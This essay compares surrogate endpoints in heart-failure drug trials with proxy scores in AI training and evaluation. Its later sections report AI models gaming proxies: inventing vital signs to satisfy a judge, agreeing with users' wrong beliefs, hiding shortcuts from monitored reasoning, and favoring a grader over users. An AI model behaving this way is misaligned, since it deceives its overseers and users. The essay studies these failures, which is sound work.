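If overstimulating the heart caused the harm, then drugs that block the stimulation might prolong life even though they weaken the heartbeat. Beta-blockers occupy the receptors through which adrenaline acts, and a failing heart usually pumps less well in the first days of treatment. For that reason, doctors avoided giving beta-blockers to heart-failure patients for many years. But in CIBIS-II, a trial of 2,647 patients published in 1999, 11.8 percent died on the beta-blocker bisoprolol, compared with 17.3 percent on placebo. A doctor who chose drugs by their effect on cardiac output over 48 hours would have picked milrinone and rejected bisoprolol.

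Ejection fraction usually rises over several months on a beta-blocker, so the measurement is less misleading if doctors wait. The success of beta-blockers supports the idea that long-term stimulation damages the heart, though it does not prove that milrinone killed people this way. Not every beta-blocker clearly prolongs life. Bucindolol did not significantly reduce deaths in a trial of about 2,700 patients.

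Extra calcium doesn't seem to be enough to explain the deaths on milrinone, because digoxin also strengthens the heartbeat by raising calcium and did not raise mortality. Digoxin, a digitalis drug, blocks a pump that moves sodium out of the cell, and the resulting buildup of sodium slows the removal of calcium. In the DIG trial (1997), 34.8 percent of some 3,400 patients on digoxin died over about three years, compared with 35.1 percent of a similar number on placebo.

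One possible reason is that digoxin also dampens the stress-hormone response, which Tariq and Aronow consider helpful in chronic heart failure. Another is that it did about as much good as harm. Among patients taking digoxin, the DIG investigators attributed somewhat fewer deaths to worsening heart failure and somewhat more to other heart problems, including presumed rhythm disturbances. Dose also seems to matter. Patients with more digoxin in their blood had higher mortality, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Adding Another Digit to Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy For Heart Failure?* But that comparison was not randomized, and sicker patients with weak kidneys clear the drug more slowly, so high levels may partly reflect illness.

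DIGIT-HF (2025) tested digitoxin, a close relative of digoxin, with doses adjusted to keep blood levels within a set range. Leiva-Murillo, Ventosa-Blázquez and Solé-González (2026), in *Interpreting the DIGIT-HF trial*, report that 27.2 percent of patients died on digitoxin and 29.5 percent on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.86 (confidence interval 0.69 to 1.07). The combined rate of death or a first hospital admission for heart failure was 18 percent lower on digitoxin. The trial enrolled little more than half its planned number of patients, and more than half of those in each group stopped their tablets for reasons other than death. It could therefore have missed a modest effect on mortality in either direction, but it makes a large increase in deaths unlikely. When their review appeared in April 2026, the Dutch DECISION trial was still testing low-dose digoxin.

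Drugs in milrinone's class also seem less dangerous at low doses. Metra, Eichhorn and Abraham (2009), in *Effects of low-dose oral enoximone administration on mortality, morbidity, and exercise capacity*, tested enoximone, a similar enzyme blocker, in patients with advanced heart failure. The low doses appeared safe but did not improve the major outcomes.

The most direct test would be a drug that strengthens the heartbeat without adding calcium. Levosimendan makes heart cells more sensitive to the calcium they already have, so it should disturb the rhythm less. But Tariq and Aronow report that in one trial it caused more rhythm disturbances, and in another it did not significantly lower mortality compared with dobutamine, an older inotrope. These results are hard to interpret because levosimendan may also block some of the enzyme that milrinone blocks.

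Omecamtiv mecarbil is a cleaner test because it acts directly on myosin, making more myosin molecules pull at the start of each beat without increasing the surge of calcium. In an earlier 20-week study, it increased the volume pumped per beat and shrank patients' enlarged ventricles. Teerlink, Diaz and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiac Myosin Activation with Omecamtiv Mecarbil in Systolic Heart Failure*, gave the drug or a placebo to 8,256 patients in the GALACTIC-HF trial. Over a median of 22 months, 37.0 percent of patients on the drug had a heart-failure emergency or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 39.1 percent on placebo, a small but statistically significant reduction. Cardiovascular deaths alone did not change (hazard ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.11), nor did deaths from all causes.

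Teerlink and colleagues attribute the extra deaths on older inotropes to calcium, and the absence of extra deaths on omecamtiv fits their view. They found the lack of any survival benefit "surprising," given how much the heart's function had improved. In the invented example's terms, omecamtiv seems to have avoided the 8 points of harm, but the 2 points of benefit did not appear. The benefit of higher output may be much smaller than cardiologists assumed. But omecamtiv's effect is mild, and it slightly slowed the heart, so it may not have raised output per minute by much.

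The drug seemed to help patients with the weakest hearts. Among those with an ejection fraction of 28 percent or less, the combined outcome fell by 16 percent, while the other half did not benefit. This makes biological sense, but the trial reported dozens of subgroups, and some will show a benefit by chance. The Duke Clinical Research Institute's *COMET-HF* page describes a new placebo-controlled trial that can test the finding. It is enrolling 1,800 patients with ejection fractions below 30 percent and should finish in April 2028.

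A rise in cardiac index is good evidence that more blood is reaching a patient's organs now, which may be what a doctor needs to know in an emergency. But it is a poor predictor of how long the patient will live on the drug. Mortality rose on milrinone, stayed the same on digoxin and omecamtiv, and fell on beta-blockers, which make pumping worse at first.

### What do heart-failure trials count now?

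*The problem with hospitalization endpoints in heart failure trials*, by Straw, Martens and colleagues, cites the milrinone trial, PROMISE, as evidence that patients can feel better without having better outcomes. According to the paper, such findings led to mandatory checks on cardiovascular safety. Meanwhile, new drugs that blocked stress hormones were prolonging life, so regulators came to expect a survival benefit.

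As treatment improved, fewer patients died during trials, so investigators needed ever larger trials to detect a difference in mortality. Most trials now use a composite endpoint, usually cardiovascular death or hospitalization for heart failure, whichever comes first. Hospitalization matters to patients in a way that cardiac index does not, but a composite gives a hospital stay the same weight as a death and can be hard to interpret. In GALACTIC-HF, 84 fewer patients had a first event on omecamtiv than on placebo. As first events, there were 33 fewer urgent outpatient visits, 26 fewer hospitalizations and 25 fewer deaths. Yet total cardiovascular deaths were slightly higher on the drug, 808 against 798. The two results differ because the composite counts only each patient's first event, which leaves out deaths that follow a hospital stay.

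A composite outcome can also hide a benefit. In the VICTOR trial of 6,105 patients, vericiguat, which relaxes blood vessels, did not significantly reduce the composite outcome. Fewer patients died on the drug, but hospitalizations for heart failure did not fall. Fierce Pharma's *Merck, Bayer's Verquvo posts perplexing trial fail in patients with stable HFrEF* reports that the investigators could not explain this. The lower death rate may be a chance finding, since the trial missed its main endpoint.

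Researchers are still looking for quicker measurements. In *Are treatment-induced changes in KCCQ scores correlated with clinical outcomes*, Fukuta found that drugs that improved scores on a symptom questionnaire also tended to improve clinical outcomes, but considered the result too preliminary for regulators to rely on. A blood marker of strain on the heart looks less promising. It fell by 10 percent in patients taking omecamtiv without any change in mortality, and Teerlink and colleagues cite two pooled analyses that found no significant link between a drug's effect on the marker and its effect on deaths.

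Even hospitalization for heart failure can act as a surrogate if the aim is to keep people out of hospital for any reason. *Heart Failure and All-Cause Hospitalizations in Patients With Heart Failure* (Sayed, ElRefaei and colleagues, 2024) examined 113 trials with 261,068 patients. For every 100 untreated patients admitted to hospital for any reason, only about 46 were admitted for heart failure. Nearly half the trials did not report hospitalizations from all causes. In the 48 trials with usable figures, treatments that reduced heart-failure admissions generally reduced all admissions, but by about half as much. In a large trial, a treatment would have to cut the odds of a heart-failure admission by 16 percent to make any reduction in all admissions nearly certain, and by 36 percent to make a reduction of at least a tenth nearly certain.

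Sayed and colleagues give digoxin as one example. In the DIG trial, it reduced the risk of hospitalization for heart failure by 28 percent but the risk of hospitalization for any cause by only 8 percent, partly because more than twice as many patients were hospitalized for digoxin poisoning as on placebo. Sayed and colleagues warn that a model built on past trials cannot predict when a treatment will cause harm by some route other than heart failure. They suggest that the FDA require trial plans to include hospitalizations from every cause.

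## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

AI developers want to know whether a system's work is good, but expert review is slow and expensive, so they often train and judge systems on cheaper scores. Some researchers have used the medical literature on surrogate endpoints to study those scores. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Prentice as well as Fleming and DeMets, and treats ratings of how an AI agent went about a task as surrogates for whether its work is sound. Four searches found no AI paper that uses the trials of milrinone, xamoterol or flosequinan themselves, but they could easily have missed one.

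*DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the case of the heart-failure drugs, because it put AI agents in roughly the position of a researcher looking for a heart drug. It simulated 20 populations of 54,000 people and asked nine AI models to work out which blood proteins cause heart disease. Every population had one planted protein that improves heart scans but increases deaths from heart disease. Claude Opus 5, the highest scorer, wrongly named this protein as a cause of disease in 44 of 60 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 25 of 60. The two models usually added that targeting the protein would worsen survival, but Opus 5 presented such treatment as beneficial six times and GPT-5.6 Sol five times. The agents also had help that cardiologists in the 1980s lacked, because their data included deaths and the answer form asked whether a treatment that improved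 the disease measure would also improve survival.

### Which variant of Goodhart's law fits the drugs?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure covered by Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant arises because a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing favorable errors. Suppose true quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally among candidates. A candidate that scores 2 points above average will then typically be only 1 point above average in true quality, which is still an improvement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough, higher scores among the top candidates can go with lower quality. A few heart drugs with very large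 hidden harms could produce that pattern, but too few drugs have had large trials to show whether they did.

In the extremal variant, the proxy reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. This describes the heart-failure drugs poorly, because milrinone only brought the average cardiac index of Baim's patients into the healthy range. The vesnarinone results give the idea some support, since more patients died on 60 milligrams than on 30. But a drug with a separate harmful effect would also do more damage at a higher dose.

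The causal variant concerns interventions. If low output is mainly a sign of damaged muscle, a drug that raises output without repairing the muscle breaks the connection between output and survival. Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest case metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades. The grades stop measuring learning, but the pupils learn no less than before. With the inotropes, however, the extra calcium or faster heartbeat that raised output may also have killed patients. The causal variant therefore fits the drugs best if one also allows for the drug itself harming patients, as with the 8 points of extra mortality in the invented example.

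The adversarial variant requires someone with different goals, such as a drug company. A regulator that accepts exercise time as evidence gives companies a reason to look for drugs that lengthen it. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures of this kind cobra effects, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Boots had strong commercial reasons to continue with flosequinan, but nothing in the record suggests that it chose the compound to exploit the fact that a drug can lengthen exercise time without improving survival, and the drug's label included the mortality figure.

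### What happens when developers train a model on a proxy?

To train a language model on human preferences, developers often first train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the team used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its ratings.

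They tracked the gold score against *d*, the square root of a standard measure of how far the language model's answers have moved from where they started. When they picked the answer with the best proxy score out of many, the gold score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where α and β are positive constants that depend partly on the size of the proxy model. The gold score rises at first, peaks when *d* is α/(2β), and returns to its starting level when *d* reaches α/β, beyond which the answers are worse than they would be with no optimization.

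*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the same pattern occurs with high probability across a wide range of simulated environments, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that it also appears in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

The drug trials do not show this rise and fall. Milrinone raised mortality at the dose PROMISE tested, and low doses of the similar drug enoximone did not improve the major outcomes. So although stopping earlier is a sensible remedy for an overoptimized language model, milrinone might not have prolonged life at any dose.

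A more recent experiment looks closer to the case of the drugs. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, trained a small language model to write medical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. A second model, the judge, scored each note for completeness. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, so the first model could score well by inventing them.

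Before training, the team tried to correct the judge by having another AI model rewrite its scoring rules using eight notes with more reliable ratings. In one version, the eight notes were typical of what the untrained model wrote. Training then raised the completeness score, but the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 percent, and quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.651 to 0.563. The quality ratings came from a stronger AI model, not physicians, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but a medical record clearly shouldn't contain an invented blood pressure.

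As with the inotropes, the same change that raised the measure caused the damage. The correction failed because invented vital signs were rare in the untrained model's notes, so eight typical notes were unlikely to reveal the problem, just as records of untreated patients could not reveal what milrinone would do. In the other version, the team drew the eight notes from a model already trained to score well with the original judge, and gave extra weight to its less common notes. After training against this corrected judge, only 1.0 percent of notes had three or more invented vital signs, and quality was 0.658, close to its starting value.

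The same team found a larger effect in a trivia task. After a user stated a wrong belief, the model gave a wrong answer 3.1 percent of the time. The team calculated that optimizing the model for a judge that rewarded agreement would raise that rate to 37.7 percent. Correcting the judge on 256 of the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33 percent, because almost all of those answers were right. When the team instead chose the 256 answers by its own method, about half of them were wrong, and the error rate fell to 2.1 percent.

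Sometimes a proxy stops working because training changes what it can detect. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so the fall in open discussion was a poor guide to how many shortcuts it was taking. This is close to Manheim and Garrabrant's metric manipulation, but the developers also lost some of their ability to see what the model was doing, whereas doctors who gave milrinone could still measure cardiac output as well as before.

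### When can an evaluation replace a test on users?

Companies face a similar problem whenever they change an AI product, for example by rewriting its instructions or switching to a new model. They can run a quick automated evaluation, or they can run an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. An A/B test is a randomized trial, with the usual drawbacks of time and cost. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) uses methods from clinical statistics to work out when a company can skip the A/B test.

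Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, treats each change to the product as one trial, with some effect on the evaluation score and some effect on users. The evaluation has trial-level surrogacy if, across many changes of the same kind, the effects on the score predict the effects on users. In the paper's main example, a customer-support chatbot, an AI judge rates whether each reply resolves the customer's problem, but the company cares about whether the problem stays resolved for seven days without a human stepping in.

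Developers usually check an AI judge by comparing its ratings with those of human raters. Good agreement means that the judge rates individual replies much as people do, but not that a change that raises the ratings will help users. Even a stricter check within each trial would not be enough, as Schultzberg proves with a constructed case. Every change in it raises the score, and the score meets Prentice's criterion because it fully accounts for the effect on users within each trial. But a higher score goes with a better outcome in half of the trials and a worse one in the other half. If all we know about the next change is that it raised the score, it is equally likely to have helped or harmed users.

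Sayed and colleagues did a trial-level analysis of this kind, comparing heart-failure admissions with all admissions across 48 trials. There are too few large trials to do the same for cardiac output, but the contrast between milrinone and beta-blockers is discouraging.

An AI judge can also get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose the old chatbot resolves 63 percent of problems and the new one 65 percent, and the judge passes 90 percent of good replies and 5 percent of bad ones. It would pass 58.55 percent of the old chatbot's replies and 60.25 percent of the new one's, so the 2-point improvement would look like 1.7 points. Now suppose the judge handles the new chatbot's writing style slightly less well and passes only 87 percent of its good replies. The new chatbot's pass rate would drop to 58.3 percent, and the same improvement would look like a loss of a quarter of a point.

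An error in the other direction could make a harmful change look helpful. Running the evaluation on more problems would make the result more precise but would not correct the error. People have to rate samples of replies from both versions to find it.

Schultzberg's decision rule limits the risk of releasing a change that doesn't help users. The chatbot example assumes a good evaluation, where changes' effects on the evaluation account for 60 percent of the variation in their effects on users. With the risk limit set at 10 percent, the company could use the evaluation alone to release 14 percent of changes and reject 6 percent. It would still need an A/B test for the other 80 percent.

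The paper also applies the rule to real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. For 183 headline changes, an AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. These ratings explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the effects on clicks. Under the rule, a new headline could be accepted without a test only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes needed an A/B test. The example shows that the rule can prevent reliance on a precise measurement of the wrong thing. It is not much evidence against AI evaluations in general, because the judge rated clarity while the outcome was clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by being unclear.

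The rule's main weakness is that it relies on the next change resembling past ones. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden group in which the score was only weakly related to the outcome. About 26 percent of the changes the rule released then failed to help, instead of at most 10 percent. A drug with an unfamiliar side effect poses the same problem, however many earlier drugs researchers have studied. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, similarly argues that correlation matters less than whether gains on the surrogate keep producing gains on the target as optimization pressure increases.

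A company that releases changes based on the evaluation alone also stops learning whether those changes help. Schultzberg therefore recommends auditing a random sample of them with A/B tests. Partway through a simulation, large gains on the score became associated with worse outcomes for users. Without audits, 31 percent of the released changes failed to help, and monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs. When the company audited 40 percent of the changes it would otherwise have released untested, it detected the problem in 96 percent of runs. Auditing at that rate requires many of the tests the method was meant to avoid, though users can receive the new version while an audit runs. PROFILE was a similar check on flosequinan, because deaths in the trial were still being counted after the FDA had approved the drug.

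### Where do drugs and AI systems differ?

Milrinone acted on the heart in the same way whether or not a trial measured mortality, but a language model can learn what its grader rewards and act on it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers favored another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored.

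Counting deaths revealed milrinone's harm because the drug could not behave differently during a trial, but a model that recognizes an audit might, and the comparison with heart drugs doesn't help with that problem. The comparison still holds for the many proxy failures that don't depend on a model having information about its grader. The model that invented vital signs, for example, only had to produce more of whatever scored well. The o3 experiment also covered a single training run and gave the models their beliefs about the grader directly, so it doesn't show how often models in ordinary use adjust their behavior to such beliefs.

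Another difference is that cardiologists could count deaths, whereas many goals for AI have no agreed final measure. Gao's team and Dandapanthula's team both used an AI model's rating as the "true" quality. Schultzberg's user outcomes include engagement and revenue, which are also proxies, since people can spend hours on a product that does them no good. No existing trial would measure whether a model's advice slightly worsens people's judgment over several years.

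Some AI tasks do have a firm outcome. Yan and colleagues asked AI agents to write tests for known software bugs. A useful test fails while the bug is present, passes once programmers have fixed it, and isn't affected by unrelated changes. The agents could see whether a test ran and failed on the faulty code, and 722 tests did. Only 28.8 percent of those met the full standard when the researchers checked them against the real fix, which they had hidden from the agents and the AI judges.

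All-cause mortality, medicine's final measure, is also incomplete, because a patient with severe heart failure may care about comfort as well as survival. Still, it counts deaths from harms that nobody thought to look for. The software check, like most AI evaluations, tests only for faults that its designers anticipated.

The scale of the search also differs. Packer counted nearly 100 new inotropes in twenty years, while a training run can try an enormous number of answers. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* argues that powerful optimization in effect selects for the places where a proxy overstates the real value. Dandapanthula and colleagues use a simple model of training that shows how this can happen. In the model, training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(β × score), where β is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose one answer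 in 1,000 is bad, and the judge overrates it enough to multiply its odds by 1,000. After training, about half the answers will be bad. A developer who checked 100 answers before training would probably have seen no bad ones.

This suggests that the drug trials understate how badly a proxy can fail under heavy optimization. But the drugs also show that a proxy can fail without a wide search, since chemists needed only one compound that raised output in a harmful way. AI developers can also repeat their experiments far more cheaply than cardiologists can. Gao's team could trace the whole curve from improvement to harm by training models repeatedly. Cardiologists would have needed a trial the size of PROMISE at every dose to do the same for milrinone.
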